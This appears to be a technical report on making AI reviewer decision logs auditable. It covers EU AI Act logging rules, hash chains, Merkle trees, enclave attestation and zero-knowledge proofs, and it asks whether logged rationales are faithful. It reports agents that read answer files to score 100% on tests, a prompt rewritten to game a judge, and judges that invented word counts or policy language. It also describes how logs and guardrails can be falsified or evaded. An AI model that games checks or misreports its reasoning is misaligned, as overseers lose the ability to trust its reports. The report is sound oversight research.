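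| Action taken | Withheld and returned to the assistant | Sent at 18:42:12 | Procedure |
| Human override | None | None | Procedure |

An auditor can check that the system recorded a decision by taking a reply from a separate list of delivered replies and looking for a record with the same identifier and text. The identifier also connects the two drafts. Without it, the log would show a "revise" and a "pass" four seconds apart, but not that they concerned the same parent.

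The times show whether the review finished before delivery. Here the reply went out one second after the verdict, so a clock accurate only to the minute could not show which came first. The ISO/IEC draft requires the system's technical documentation to justify the accuracy of any timestamps.

The verdict and the action need separate fields because software does not always carry out a verdict. In the case from Anthropic's bug bounty, the software kept sending text that the classifier had flagged, but a record of the verdict alone would have shown a successful block.

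The reviewer's settings include its temperature, which controls how much chance affects the model's word choices, and its seed, a number that fixes the random choices. The version of the instructions also matters because small changes to a prompt can alter the verdicts, as Hu's tests showed.

If a pharmacist overrules the reviewer, the record should keep the old verdict and add the new one, with the pharmacist's name, the time and the reason. Suppose the reviewer wrongly flags 90 drafts and pharmacists release 20 of them. If the software replaces those 20 verdicts with "pass", the log will show only 70 false alarms, and the reviewer will look more accurate than it is.

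The pharmacist needs both the customer's message and the output to judge whether the decision was right. The cited principle and the rationale save time but are not essential.

### What an auditor loses with one field missing

Suppose the chain changed Principle 2 on 1 October. Version 3 required the assistant to ask for a child's weight only if the child was under two. Version 4 requires it to ask whenever the dose depends on weight. That day's log contains a "pass" for a draft that gave a dose for a four-year-old without asking. The pass was correct under version 3 but missed a violation under version 4. If the record omits the version, the auditor can't tell whether the pass was a mistake. The date may not help, because some of the chain's servers may have loaded the new version hours after others.

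The same gap makes trends hard to interpret. If "revise" verdicts under Principle 2 rise from 10 a day to 40, the assistant may have become worse or the rule may have become stricter.

Someone can edit a constitution without changing its version number, so the hazard-analysis tool in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* stores a hash of the constitution with every run, along with the model, temperature and seed. Its developers had analysed how such tools can fail, and the hazards they found included a constitution that changes between runs and two documents attributed to different model versions. A hash can show that the text changed but can't recover the earlier wording, so the operator also has to archive each version.

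If the log omits the trigger score, an auditor can see that a reply skipped review but cannot tell why. Suppose a customer complains about a reply that recommended a dangerous "two teaspoons", and the log shows that the reply was not reviewed. A score of 0.29 would suggest that the threshold was slightly too high. A score of 0.02 would mean that the classifier did not detect the dose at all, so lowering the threshold would be a poor remedy. A score of 0.64 would point to a software fault, because the draft should have gone to review.

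Saved scores also help the chain plan. If 400 of last week's 10,000 drafts scored between 0.20 and 0.30, lowering the threshold to 0.20 would have added at most 400 reviews. The chain could recalculate lost scores only if it had kept both the drafts and the old classifier.

### Entries for passes and unreviewed outputs

A review log needs an entry for every reviewed output, including those that pass. Suppose the pharmacy's triggers send 200 of 1,000 drafts to review, the reviewer flags 30, and the chain logs only those 30. A pharmacist can read them and work out the reviewer's precision. But the log does not distinguish the 170 drafts that passed review from the 800 that skipped it, so an auditor can't calculate the escalation rate or look for violations that the reviewer missed. If the software loses the entry for a flagged draft, the auditor also can't tell that draft from one that passed.

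A log could hold a minimal entry for every output, including those that were not reviewed. Each entry would need the time, the request identifier, a hash of the output, the trigger result and score, the constitution version, and either the verdict or the words "not reviewed". At about 300 bytes per entry, a million entries would take up about 300 megabytes, which is cheap to store. An auditor could then draw a random sample from a complete list of outputs.

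The draft standards do not clearly require such entries. Under the ISO/IEC draft, organisations choose which events to log based on risk and must document and justify their criteria. A company could decide that an ordinary pass carries no risk and leave it out. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a draft European standard on logging, defines an event broadly enough to include an expected change that does not occur. A review that should have taken place but didn't would fit this definition, but the definition alone does not create a duty to log it.

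When a reviewer returns no verdict, perhaps because it timed out or its answer was cut off, the record has to state this and show whether the software delivered the draft anyway. When one model gave the hazard-analysis tool eight truncated answers, the tool logged each as an explicit fallback and did not present the analysis as complete. According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German engineering association, the international draft requires logs of such failures to capture the failed operation, any retries and fallbacks, and whether the system notified the user or escalated the problem.

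### Keeping the text or only its hash

The pharmacy's records contain a child's age and symptoms. Other conversations will mention pregnancies, psychiatric medicines and the names of relatives. A log that keeps these details in full becomes a second collection of medical information, and a leak could expose what Principle 5 is meant to protect.

The chain could instead store only hashes of the messages and outputs. If the parent later produced a copy of the reply, an auditor could hash it and compare the result with the stored hash to check that the copy was exact. But nobody can recover the text from the hash, so without a copy, a pharmacist could not read the reply and decide whether it was safe. The log could still help show that a review took place and which constitution applied, but not whether the verdict was right.

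The hazard-analysis tool stores only hashes of its prompts and responses unless the user turns on full-text logging. This works reasonably well because the tool also saves the finished analysis for the engineer, but at the pharmacy, the only other copy of the reply may be on the parent's phone.

Hashes also protect privacy less well than they appear to. The assistant's replies are short and predictable, so someone with access to the log could hash "You can give her 5 ml every four hours", then try 6 ml and 7 ml until a hash matched. Adding a secret value to each reply before hashing it prevents this, provided that the secret is not stored in the log. The reviewer's rationale needs protection too, because hashing a message about a pregnancy does little good if the rationale mentions the pregnancy in plain text.

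Another option is to remove names and other identifying details and keep the rest. This protects customers and still allows most checks, but checking a response against the constitution may require some of the removed details. If the software removes the child's age and weight, a pharmacist can't tell whether the assistant had the facts required by Principle 2.

A sensible compromise is to keep hashes of all outputs, and to keep the full text of every flagged output and a random 1% of the others for a limited period. With 1,000,000 outputs and 500 flags, the chain would hold about 10,500 full texts. However, if the reviewer passed a harmful reply, its full text would probably not be in the sample, and the auditor would have to rely on the customer to supply it.

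If the record contains the full text, an auditor can run the reviewer again, but the second verdict may differ from the first. The hazard-analysis tool sends the seed and temperature to the model's provider, and its developers warn that this does not guarantee identical output. They also repeated one analysis with three different seeds at temperature 0. The standard deviation of the number of unsafe actions in the analysis was 18% of the mean with no constitution in the prompt and 2.4% with the full constitution. A different verdict on a second run is therefore weak evidence that the log is false, since the case may only have been close to the boundary.

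### What European law requires

Under Article 12 of the EU AI Act, a high-risk AI system must be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying when the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, monitoring it after it reaches the market, and helping the organisation that uses it monitor its operation.

For most systems, such as one that answers customers' questions, the article does not specify which fields a log should contain. It sets a minimum list only for remote biometric identification, such as searching for faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. This is fairly close to a decision record, since it identifies what the input was compared against and who reviewed the result.

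Article 12 also applies only to high-risk systems. These include systems for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as biometric identification and hiring, and certain AI systems in products covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I. An AI shop assistant that answers questions about syrup may fall outside both groups, in which case Article 12 would not require the pharmacy to keep a log. Under a 2026 amendment, the article applies to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to Annex I systems from 2 August 2028.

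As adopted in 2024, Articles 19 and 26 require both the provider of a high-risk system and the organisation that uses it to keep the automatically generated logs under their control for at least six months. The period must also suit the system's purpose, and other laws, particularly on data protection, can change it. Six months may be too short for some errors. Where a system could cause irreversible harm, the CEN draft would extend retention until people can identify the harm and attribute it.

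That draft also explains what traceability means under Article 12. An authority or the provider must be able to reconstruct enough of how the system worked from the logs to verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. These checks are procedural, so a log could satisfy the definition without enabling a pharmacist to judge any single reply.

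### Standards still in draft

The international draft, ISO/IEC 24970, covers the technical side of logging, including what triggers an entry, what it contains and who may read it. The European draft, prEN 18229-1, connects this material to the Act. If the EU cites the finished European standard in its Official Journal, systems that conform to it will be presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture* that this division avoids developing the same technical rules twice.

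Neither standard was final when Smith wrote in June 2026. The international standard had reached its final draft, and the European one had gone out for comment on 28 May. In September, a European catalogue of standards still listed ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* as a final draft. The European standard is planned for publication on 30 May 2027, about six months before Article 12 begins to apply to Annex III systems.

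Current guidance on AI agents calls for a much fuller record. Under its principle of auditability, authorised parties must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, both during a task and afterwards. The log therefore has to include each tool the agent used, the parameters it supplied and the outcome, as well as the plans it rejected. If the pharmacy's assistant could place orders, an auditor would need more than its final message to establish which product it ordered, who it was for and what information the assistant relied on.

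Laws, standards and guidance are good evidence of what operators should record, but they don't show how many operators do so or whether their records are accurate. Readers can also take them to require more than they do. Article 12, for example, requires automatic recording and traceability, but its text doesn't mention tampering or protecting the logs from alteration. People still commonly claim that it requires tamper-evident logs, meaning logs built so that people can detect later changes.

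The wording of Article 12 would allow the pharmacy to keep its records in an ordinary database, where an administrator could change "pass" to "revise" without leaving a trace. The draft standards come closer to requiring protection against tampering. The ISO/IEC draft requires organisations to identify their security requirements for protecting integrity, but lists checks for tampering only among the steps that logging can include. The CEN draft has a clause on log protection and defines integrity as accuracy and completeness.

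## What can be proved about a decision log

Cryptographic techniques can expose later changes to a log, even when the auditor doesn't trust the administrator who keeps it. They are less effective at exposing omissions, where the software never wrote a record, and they can't show whether a reviewer's verdict was right.

### Hash chains

The hashes in the pharmacy's records, also called digests, come from a cryptographic hash function. SHA-256, a common one, turns a text of any length into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) relies on collision resistance, which means that nobody can feasibly find two different texts with the same digest. An administrator therefore can't feasibly rewrite a record without changing its digest.

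A hash chain links the records by including each digest in the calculation of the next:

L_i = H(L_{i−1} || record_i)

H is the hash function, || joins two texts end to end, and L_0 is a fixed starting value. Suppose the pharmacy's log has three records, with invented digests shortened to four characters. After a complaint, an administrator changes the verdict in record 2 from "pass" to "revise".

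| Record | Digest stored in the log | Digest recalculated after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Request 58301, revise | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2. Request 58302, pass (changed to "revise") | a94f | 5e20 |
| 3. Request 58303, pass | 03bd | d816 |

Record 3 still has its original text, but its digest no longer matches because the calculation now starts from 5e20. An auditor who recalculates the chain will find the first mismatch at record 2. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes an authorisation system for AI agents that also includes a sequence number in each hash, so its checking program can distinguish a missing row from an edited one.

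The chain has two weaknesses. An administrator who can write to the log can also replace the stored digests with 5e20 and d816, so that everything matches again. And if the embarrassing record is the last one, the administrator can delete it, and records 1 and 2 will still have the correct digests, 7c1e and a94f. As *BioFirewall* (2026) explains, every prefix of a valid chain is itself a valid chain, so a shortened log looks just like one that was always short.

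Both weaknesses disappear if someone outside the administrator's control knows the latest digest and the number of records. Suppose the pharmacy sends its auditor the message "3 records, latest digest 03bd" at 18:45. If the log later has only two records, or if its third digest is d816, the auditor will notice. The pharmacy could also publish the message somewhere it can't edit.

A digital signature helps prove where the message came from. The pharmacy signs it with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The pharmacy then can't deny having sent it. But signing is not enough if the pharmacy keeps the signed messages to itself. It probably signed "2 records, latest digest a94f" a minute earlier, so it could delete record 3 and present that older message as the latest.

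Records written after the last message remain unprotected. *Safety Does Not Compose* (2026) states this limit for a similar design, whose checkpoints authenticate the log's digest and length. If the pharmacy reviews 200 drafts an hour and sends a message every hour, an administrator could remove up to 200 of the newest records without detection. Sending a message every minute would reduce that to three or four.

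Some systems add a secret key to the hash calculation so that a person without the key can't recalculate the chain. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) tested such a chain with 500 tampering attempts, and the check detected all of them. The five methods of tampering included editing a middle entry, deleting it, swapping two entries and forging digests. These results mostly confirm that the software implements the mathematics correctly. None of the methods removed entries from the end of the log, and a key doesn't protect against an operator who holds it.

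A chain can also survive the deletion of private information. When a retention period ends, *aiAuthZ* erases the encrypted text of old entries but keeps their rows. Each row's hash covers a digest of the text, not the text itself, so the chain can still be verified. The pharmacy could erase a child's symptoms from its log this way once it no longer needs them.

### Merkle trees

To check one record against the latest digest of a chain, an auditor needs every record that came after it. This is slow for a long log and would show one customer's auditor the records of many other customers. A Merkle tree avoids both problems by arranging the hashes in pairs.

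With four records, the software hashes each record to get h₁, h₂, h₃ and h₄. It then hashes the pairs, and finally hashes the two results together:

root = H( H(h₁ || h₂) || H(h₃ || h₄) )

Suppose the parent wants proof that record 3, about her own question, is in the log. The pharmacy gives her the record and two hashes, h₄ and H(h₁ || h₂). She hashes her record to get h₃, combines it with h₄, combines the result with H(h₁ || h₂), and compares the final value with the published root. If the two match, the record is in the tree. She learns nothing readable about the other three records unless someone can guess their contents from the hashes.

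This is called an inclusion proof. It needs one hash for each level of the tree, and doubling the number of records adds only one level. Sixteen levels are enough for 65,536 records and 17 for 131,072, so a proof for a log of 100,000 records needs 17 hashes. At 32 bytes per hash, the proof is 544 bytes long.

The root has the same function as the latest digest in a chain, so somebody else still has to hold it, and it matters who does. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) points out that AWS's CloudTrail service supplies digests for its customers' cloud logs, but customers then have to trust AWS. Trusting AWS is reasonable in a dispute between the pharmacy and a parent, but not in a dispute with AWS itself.

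### Waiting for storage

A record can also disappear without anyone tampering with it. Software normally hands a new record to the operating system, which holds it in memory for a while before writing it to the drive. If the power fails before then, the record is lost. Suppose the pharmacy's assistant sends a reply at 18:42:12 and the server fails a twentieth of a second later. The parent has the reply, but after the restart the log ends with the previous record, and the hash chain shows no break.

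The only way to prevent this is to wait until the record is safely stored before releasing the decision. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) measures how waiting affects performance in RuntimeGuard-AI V2, a prototype from August 2026. For each request, the prototype applies a policy, writes a record and returns a signed receipt. The receipt identifies the request and the record, gives the record's sequence number, and shows whether storage was complete when the prototype issued the receipt.

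Beshane compared four settings that differ in what the software does before returning the decision. The figures are medians of 20 runs, each with 1,000 measured requests, four parallel workers and 2,048-byte prompts.

| Before returning the decision | Median latency | Requests per second |
|---|---|---|
| Apply the policy, keep no record | 0.001 ms | 1,717,597 |
| Write a record to memory and sign the receipt | 0.14 ms | 27,193 |
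| Wait until the drive has stored the data | 16.0 ms | 240 |
| Wait until the drive has stored the data and file details | 16.0 ms | 244 |

Waiting for storage therefore made the system more than 100 times slower. Extra workers did not help, because the prototype writes records one at a time to preserve their order. The median delay rose from about 4 ms with one worker to 16 ms with four and 32 ms with eight, while throughput stayed near 243 requests a second. Most of the 16 ms was spent queuing behind the other workers.

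These delays are small compared with the time a model needs for a review. The faster of the two guard models in the *RealGuard* comparison took 57 ms to return a verdict. A rate of 240 records a second is more than 20 million a day, far more than a pharmacy chain is likely to need. An operator with thousands of reviews a second would have more difficulty. It could run several logs in parallel or store many records in one write, but Beshane measured neither.

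The prototype also groups records into Merkle trees. Building and signing a tree of 100,000 records took 97 ms, and checking an inclusion proof took about 0.004 ms. The cryptography therefore takes little time, and storage accounts for nearly all of the overhead of a durable log.

All of these numbers come from one author, using one Apple M4 Pro computer and one simple policy that matches text patterns. The tests left out network delays and the time a language model would take. Beshane is fairly careful about the limits, partly because the paper on the first version of the system reported performance that the released software did not reproduce. The new version also drops the first version's zero-knowledge component. Even the strictest setting relies on the drive having stored the data when it reports success, and it does not protect against the loss of the drive.

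A signed receipt is useful even when the record was only in memory. If the parent's phone keeps the receipt and the server loses the record, she can still prove that the record existed. She can also ask the pharmacy for the record and its inclusion proof, which it could not supply if it had deleted the record.

### Entries nobody wrote

If the software never writes a record, there is nothing to hash. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) turns this observation into a short proof. For the pharmacy, the proof compares two possible histories of the same day. In one, the assistant sent 1,000 replies containing doses, and the software reviewed and logged all of them. In the other, it sent 1,001, and one skipped review and left no record. The log, including its signatures and digests, is identical in both cases. An auditor who sees only the log has to give the same answer in both, so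 the auditor can't truthfully confirm that every such reply went through review.

A violation is easier to prove. If a delivered reply contains a dose, and the review log is known to be complete for that day but has no entry for it, that reply refutes the claim. If the log for that hour is missing because of a failed migration, Zhao recommends calling the case undecidable and naming the lost record. The proof assumes a simplified model in which independent records are always accurate, and Zhao has not tested the method on a real audit.

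The program that runs an AI agent, called a harness, usually also writes its log. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to one harness and then made the harness write false records. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain was still valid in all 28 runs, because it protects records only from changes made after the harness writes them.

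They also found records missing by accident. SWE-agent, a popular harness, accepts only one tool call at a time. When a model sent several, the harness rejected the reply and logged neither the reply nor the rejection. For this reason or a similar one, 19 of 28 runs in one set had incomplete records, and nothing in them showed that anything was missing.

Changes to a log can be detected by comparing it with a second record kept by someone else. Dai and colleagues kept their own ledger of the messages that passed between the harness and the model, then checked the harness's record against it for missing and invented entries. In a test with rules fixed in advance, this comparison detected 64 of 66 altered records and flagged none of the 84 unaltered ones. None of the 16 agent frameworks they examined keeps a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

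The company that carries the pharmacy's chat messages could keep the second record. It would need to store only a request number, a time and a hash for each delivered reply. An auditor could then look for replies without a review and for reviews without a reply. A log kept by another team at the pharmacy would be weaker evidence, since both teams answer to the same management.

### Two versions of the same log

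An operator with a signing key can keep two versions of the same log. Suppose record 2 is "revise" in the version the pharmacy shows to a regulator and "pass" in the version it shows to an insurer. Each version has a consistent chain and a valid signature, so neither the regulator nor the insurer will find anything wrong. They will discover the difference only if they compare the latest digests.

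Beshane's prototype has this weakness and a related one. An operator could restore an old copy of the whole log, which would be valid but would lack every entry made since. The usual protection against both is a public place where everyone sees the same digests. Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs for website certificates, does this on a large scale with Merkle trees. *Agent Flight Recorder* uses a blockchain for the same purpose. A small operator could get much of the benefit by sending the same message to two parties who are willing to compare what they receive.

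### Proving that the reviewer ran

A decision log may be false even if it is complete, nobody has altered it, and everyone has the same copy. The pharmacy's software could write "reviewer: exact model version, verdict: pass" for every draft without calling any reviewer, or call a cheaper model than the one named. A signature would prove only that the pharmacy's software signed the entry.

Trusted hardware offers some protection against this. Some processors and cloud services can run a program in an isolated area, called an enclave, that the operator can't alter while the program is running. The hardware calculates a hash of the program's code when it starts, and can later include that hash in a signed statement called an attestation. Anyone who has the source code can calculate the expected hash and compare it with the one in the attestation.

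Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, applied this to output review. They put an open-source guardrail into an enclave on AWS, inside a program that handles everything going into and out of the agent. Each attestation includes a hash of the user's message and the reply:

d = Hash(x, r)

Here x is the message and r is the reply. The parent can check that the hash of the code belongs to the published guardrail and that d matches the conversation on her screen. The operator's prompts stay private because the agent is a secret input to the program.

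In simulated attacks, the check detected a changed line of guardrail code in all 10 attempts, and a changed reply or attestation in all 200 others. The guardrail and the agent ran 25% to 38% slower in the enclave, although individual times varied widely. Each attestation took about 100 ms to produce and 5 ms to check. The server cost 18.5 times as much, mainly because an enclave needs more memory. The price rose from about 1 cent to 19 cents an hour, which most businesses could afford.

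In these experiments, the guardrail sent the text to a copy of Llama Guard 3 hosted by another company. The hardware could attest that the program asked that service for a verdict, but not that the service ran Llama Guard 3. Attesting to that would require running the model in an enclave too. Each attestation also covers only one reply. If the pharmacy sends another reply without an attestation, the parent can't tell whether it was reviewed.

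The parent also has to trust the hardware. Jin and colleagues assume that AWS measures the code correctly and protects its signing keys. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), which describes an attested gateway for language models, notes that researchers have broken enclaves, for instance by observing side effects of the processor's work. It also treats restoring old data as a separate problem, so outside copies of the digest are still needed even with an enclave.

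### Proofs without trusted hardware

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a calculation was done correctly without revealing its secret inputs. In principle, the pharmacy could prove that a particular model, given this draft and this constitution, produced the verdict "pass". It would not have to publish the model, and the parent would not have to trust a hardware maker. The obstacle is the amount of computation needed to generate the proof.

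*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an established system, zkLLM, on a model with 7 billion parameters. zkLLM took 388 seconds to produce one proof and 2.4 seconds to check it. The paper's own method commits to the calculation in about 6 ms and then opens small parts of it for inspection. It is much faster because it replaces standard cryptographic assumptions with weaker ones about how the internal values of different models differ.

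Proving is getting faster. *Sable* (2026) gives proving times per parameter and token of 30.2 trillionths of a second for zkLLM and 0.56 trillionths for FlashProve, a newer system. At those rates, a proof for a reviewer with 8 billion parameters that reads 1,000 tokens would take about four minutes with zkLLM and four and a half seconds with FlashProve. The comparison is rough because the two systems ran on different hardware and different kinds of model.

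Four and a half seconds is too long to add to every chat reply, but it would be acceptable in a later audit. If the log already contains a hash of each review, an auditor could pick 100 entries at random and request proofs only for those. At FlashProve's rate, the 100 proofs would take less than eight minutes.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) raises a problem besides speed, which is that systems like FlashProve prove a whole-number version of the model, while operators run models with floating-point numbers. When a decision is close, the two versions can give different outputs, and an honest operator then can't produce a proof. Song's system instead checks a random selection of steps from the model as it really ran. This took 450 seconds of graphics-processor time for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters. At its default settings, the system also tolerates errors in steps that make up just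 under half of the computation. It can therefore catch an operator who replaces the whole model with a cheaper one, but not one who skips or simplifies a smaller part of the calculation. The first version of Song's system doesn't cover an external classifier such as the pharmacy's reviewer unless the operator registers it as a separate model.

Song also says that the proof shows that the provider has a valid record of the calculation, not which machine performed it. Nor does the proof establish when the calculation took place. The pharmacy could send the parent a dose, run the reviewer that night, and still produce a valid proof of the review. To show that the review came first, the pharmacy would need a receipt or a published digest from before the delivery. The enclave in Jin and colleagues' design handles this better because the reply has to pass through the guardrail before delivery.

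The decision whether to send a draft to review also needs evidence, since a faulty trigger can keep a draft from reaching an honest reviewer. *VeriRouter* (2026) deals with a similar decision about which of several models should answer a request. Its proofs add 4.08 seconds when the system chooses a model for every turn of a conversation, and 0.11 seconds when it keeps the same model for the whole session. Proofs for a trigger may take a different amount of time, but these figures suggest that proving a selection can be practical if the system doesn't repeat it constantly.

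### Why no proof covers correctness

Suppose the pharmacy had all of this, and the evidence showed that the named reviewer examined the draft "You can give her 10 ml every four hours" before delivery and passed it. The verdict would still be wrong. Proving that a program ran does not prove that its output was correct.

Jin and colleagues make this point with their own guardrail, which caught only 54% of unsafe content in their test. They warn developers not to advertise an attestation as proof of safety. A dishonest developer could study the open-source guardrail, find replies it wrongly accepts, and attach a valid attestation to each one.

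Formal methods can reveal some properties of the reviewer itself. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) searched classifiers mathematically for regions of their internal representations where harmful content could pass as harmless, and found such regions in every classifier it tested. This is useful to a developer, but an auditor can't use it to determine whether a particular verdict was right. Proving a verdict right or wrong would require defining a violation precisely enough for a program to check, which is hard for a rule like the pharmacy's Principle 2.

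| Property of the log | What supports it | What it still depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | A hash chain or Merkle tree whose latest digest another party holds | That party keeping the digest and comparing it with others; records newer than the digest have no protection |
| Complete | Comparison with a list of delivered replies that another party writes | Every reply passing through that party |
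| Durable | Waiting for storage before releasing the decision | The drive working as documented, and copies in case it is lost |
| Actually executed | An attestation from trusted hardware, or a cryptographic proof of the model's calculation | The hardware maker or cloud provider in one case, and a great deal of computation in the other |
| Correct | None | A competent person reading the question and the reply |

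## Whether the logged reasons explain the verdicts

Even if nobody has altered the log and the named reviewer did run, the logged reasons may not be what led to the verdicts. In the pharmacy's record, the verdict on the first draft is "revise" and the rationale is "Gives a dose, but the parent has stated neither weight nor strength." A pharmacist can confirm that the rationale is true, but can't tell from the record whether it explains the verdict. The reviewer may have reacted to the letters "ml" or to the mention of a child, then written the explanation that best fitted the constitution.

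A rationale is faithful if it states the considerations that actually produced the verdict. A faithful rationale can still be a bad one. If the reviewer approves a dose because it believes all four-year-olds weigh the same, and writes this down, the rationale is faithful even though the verdict is wrong.

### The case for written reasons

Developers often present written reasons as a way to inspect a review. Bell and colleagues write that Reflect-Reasoning, which trains a model to assess and revise its own drafts, produces "an auditable trace of how the model evaluated its draft against each principle". OpenAI says that understanding how gpt-oss-safeguard reasons about a policy is critical to using the model well.

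Written reasoning can reveal what an answer alone would not. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes AI agents that reviewed contracts and scored 100% on 47 test cases. The agents had found files containing the expected answers. Without access to those files, the same system scored 68.1%. A faulty test case that no agent could pass without cheating had exposed the problem, but the reasoning showed how the cheating worked. One agent wrote that it would output the exact string it had found in the files.

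A bad reason can also reveal a mistake that the score alone would not. In Wahi's tests, a model rating software gave 4 out of 5 to a library that silently discarded every error, and praised this as defensive programming. An engineer who reads that explanation can see the mistake at once.

A model can write a plausible rationale for a verdict it reached in some other way. Training doesn't necessarily prevent this. The rewards in the second stage of Reflect-Reasoning's training depend on format, length and comparisons between replies, but not on whether the critique led to the revision. A model that wrote a sensible critique, ignored it and improved the reply anyway would earn the same reward as one that used its critique to make the same improvements.

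Rewarding the explanations themselves can make the problem worse. In another of Wahi's cases, a program rewrote an agent's prompt to raise its score, which came partly from a model that compared the agent's explanations with those of human reviewers. The program made the agent begin every explanation with a fixed preamble full of terms the model scored highly. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no more precise at finding defects.

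### Reasons written before, after or on request

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token can depend only on what came before it. A rationale can therefore influence a reviewer's verdict only if the reviewer writes the rationale first.

| When the reviewer's explanation is written | Could the written text have influenced the verdict? | Example among guard models |
|---|---|---|
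| Before the verdict | Yes, although the verdict may ignore it | GuardReasoner |
| Immediately after the verdict | No | ThinkGuard |
| Later, when an auditor asks | No | RealGuard |

An explanation written after the verdict played no part in the choice but can still be accurate, since the model may have taken the same considerations into account internally before choosing.

Wahi tested the order of rationale and score on a model that rated 54 directories of computer code from 1 to 5. Four rewrites of the scoring criteria left the share of ratings that exactly matched the reference between 42.6% and 46.3%, no better than the original version. The next attempt kept the criteria unchanged but required the rationale before the score. Exact matches rose from 42.6% to 51.9%, and the average error fell from 0.72 points to 0.57. According to Wahi, a model that writes the score first is committed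 to it and then generates reasons to justify it.

The percentages make the improvement look larger than it is. It amounts to 28 matched directories instead of 23, and the original version had already matched 25. Each version ran once, and all the models came from one family. People rated only 15 of the 54 directories, and a model calibrated against their ratings supplied the other 39 reference ratings.

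If the gain is real, writing the rationale first changed some of the scores, which is necessary for a rationale of this kind to be faithful. But the gain doesn't show that the scores followed from the reasons given. The pharmacy could easily make the same change, because its reviewer already writes a rationale and the software would only wait slightly longer for the verdict. An auditor could then tell from the archived instructions whether the rationale or the verdict came first, if the record includes the version of the instructions used.

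### The same verdict for different reasons

If a reviewer gives the same verdict every time but a different reason each time, some of those reasons may not be the real ones. *The Stability Trap* (Shergadwala, 2026) measured how often this happens. Four models wrote 320 performance reviews and career statements for 80 invented employees. The same four models then judged every text against yes-or-no criteria, such as whether it stayed within a word limit or had a constructive tone. Each judge repeated the review 90 times at temperature 0.

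The judges nearly always repeated their verdicts. Average agreement was above 99% for both kinds of text and for both factual and stylistic criteria. To compare the justifications, Shergadwala extracted the main number, quotation or assertion from each one and had a program group those that matched. Reasoning stability is

R = (number of runs in the largest group / total number of runs) × 100

Suppose the pharmacy ran its review 90 times and got "revise" every time. If 40 rationales cited the missing weight, 30 cited the missing strength and 20 cited the failure to refer the parent to a pharmacist, verdict agreement would be 100% and R would be 44%. R varied widely in the experiment.

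| Criterion | Reasoning stability |
|---|---|
| The performance review has no more than 200 words | 19.4% |
| The career statement is action-oriented | 35.2% |
| The performance review avoids absolute terms such as "always" | 46.5% |
| The headline is a punchy slogan | 83.3% |
| The performance review includes at least two project examples | 95.9% |

The word counts are the clearest problem. A judge might report 185 words in one run and 192 in the next, and pass the text both times because both are under 200. A text has only one correct count, so at most one group of runs can be right. If the grouping worked as intended, at least 80% of the stated counts were wrong. The verdicts probably came from a rough impression of length, which may be good enough to decide whether a text is too long, but "185 words" in a log looks like a measurement.

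The low figures for style are less worrying, because a career statement may contain both "transform" and "lead", and either is a fair example of action-oriented language. The grouping also had to be strict enough to separate 155 from 156, so it may have separated sentences that meant the same thing in different words.

High stability doesn't prove faithfulness either, since a judge could repeat the same false reason 90 times. Shergadwala acknowledges that the experiment measured consistency, not accuracy. It also used older models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. The output format listed the justification before the answer, so if the judges followed that order, asking for reasons first did not stop them from inventing word counts.

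The experiment left out conditional rules ("if X, do Y"). When Y is missing from an output, a judge without other information can't tell whether the model broke the rule or X was false. The pharmacy's Principles 2 and 4 are conditional, so the results provide little evidence about how consistently a reviewer would explain its verdicts on them.

### Explanations made for the audit

*RealGuard* separates the decision from the explanation. Its guard model feeds its internal numbers back in as its next input, up to six times, and then outputs its labels without writing out its reasoning. If an auditor wants an explanation, a second, smaller model called the audit decoder writes one, using the conversation and the guard's internal numbers as input.

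This saves time because most verdicts never need an explanation. The largest version, with 8 billion parameters, takes about 245 milliseconds to produce an explanation, and does so only on request. To explain an old verdict, however, the operator needs the full conversation and either the same version of the guard or a saved copy of its internal numbers.

The developers report that another language model, Qwen3.5-27B, judged 87.73% of the decoder's explanations for this version acceptable. It accepted explanations that were broadly consistent with the conversation and gave enough support for a judgement, even if they were brief or incomplete. When people applied the same criteria to 386 explanations, they agreed with the model on 94.8%. This is reasonable evidence that most of the explanations would be usable in an audit.

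The acceptability score isn't evidence of faithfulness, because neither the model nor the people checked what had caused the guard's verdict. The developers also trained a decoder that received the conversation but none of the guard's internal numbers. It had no information about how the guard had reached its verdict, yet 83.75% of its explanations were acceptable, only four percentage points lower than the score for the decoder that did receive those numbers.

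The training data also limits what the decoder can learn about the guard. The decoder learned to reproduce shortened rationales from an existing dataset. Those rationales explain the correct labels for the training examples and do not come from the guard's internal calculations. The guard's internal numbers seem to help the decoder write better explanations, but the developers state that usefulness for review "does not establish causal faithfulness".

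In one of their examples, a user asks whether "digoxen" is fatal, and the assistant answers that it is not. Digoxin is a heart medicine that can kill in an overdose, so the guard was wrong to label the answer harmless. The decoder's explanation was that the answer provided factual information without negative implications. A pharmacist would notice the error, but an auditor without medical knowledge might find the explanation convincing.

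### Rules that nobody wrote

A reviewer that reads the constitution can also cite a rule that isn't in it. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard may invent policy language in its reasoning, whether it is referring to the operator's policy or to OpenAI's own policies. The company connects this with its decision not to directly optimise the model's reasoning, and supports the argument that developers should consider how their choices affect the ability to monitor reasoning. Without such optimisation, the model probably has less incentive to write reasoning merely to please a grader, but its reasoning also contains mistakes that the training might have removed.

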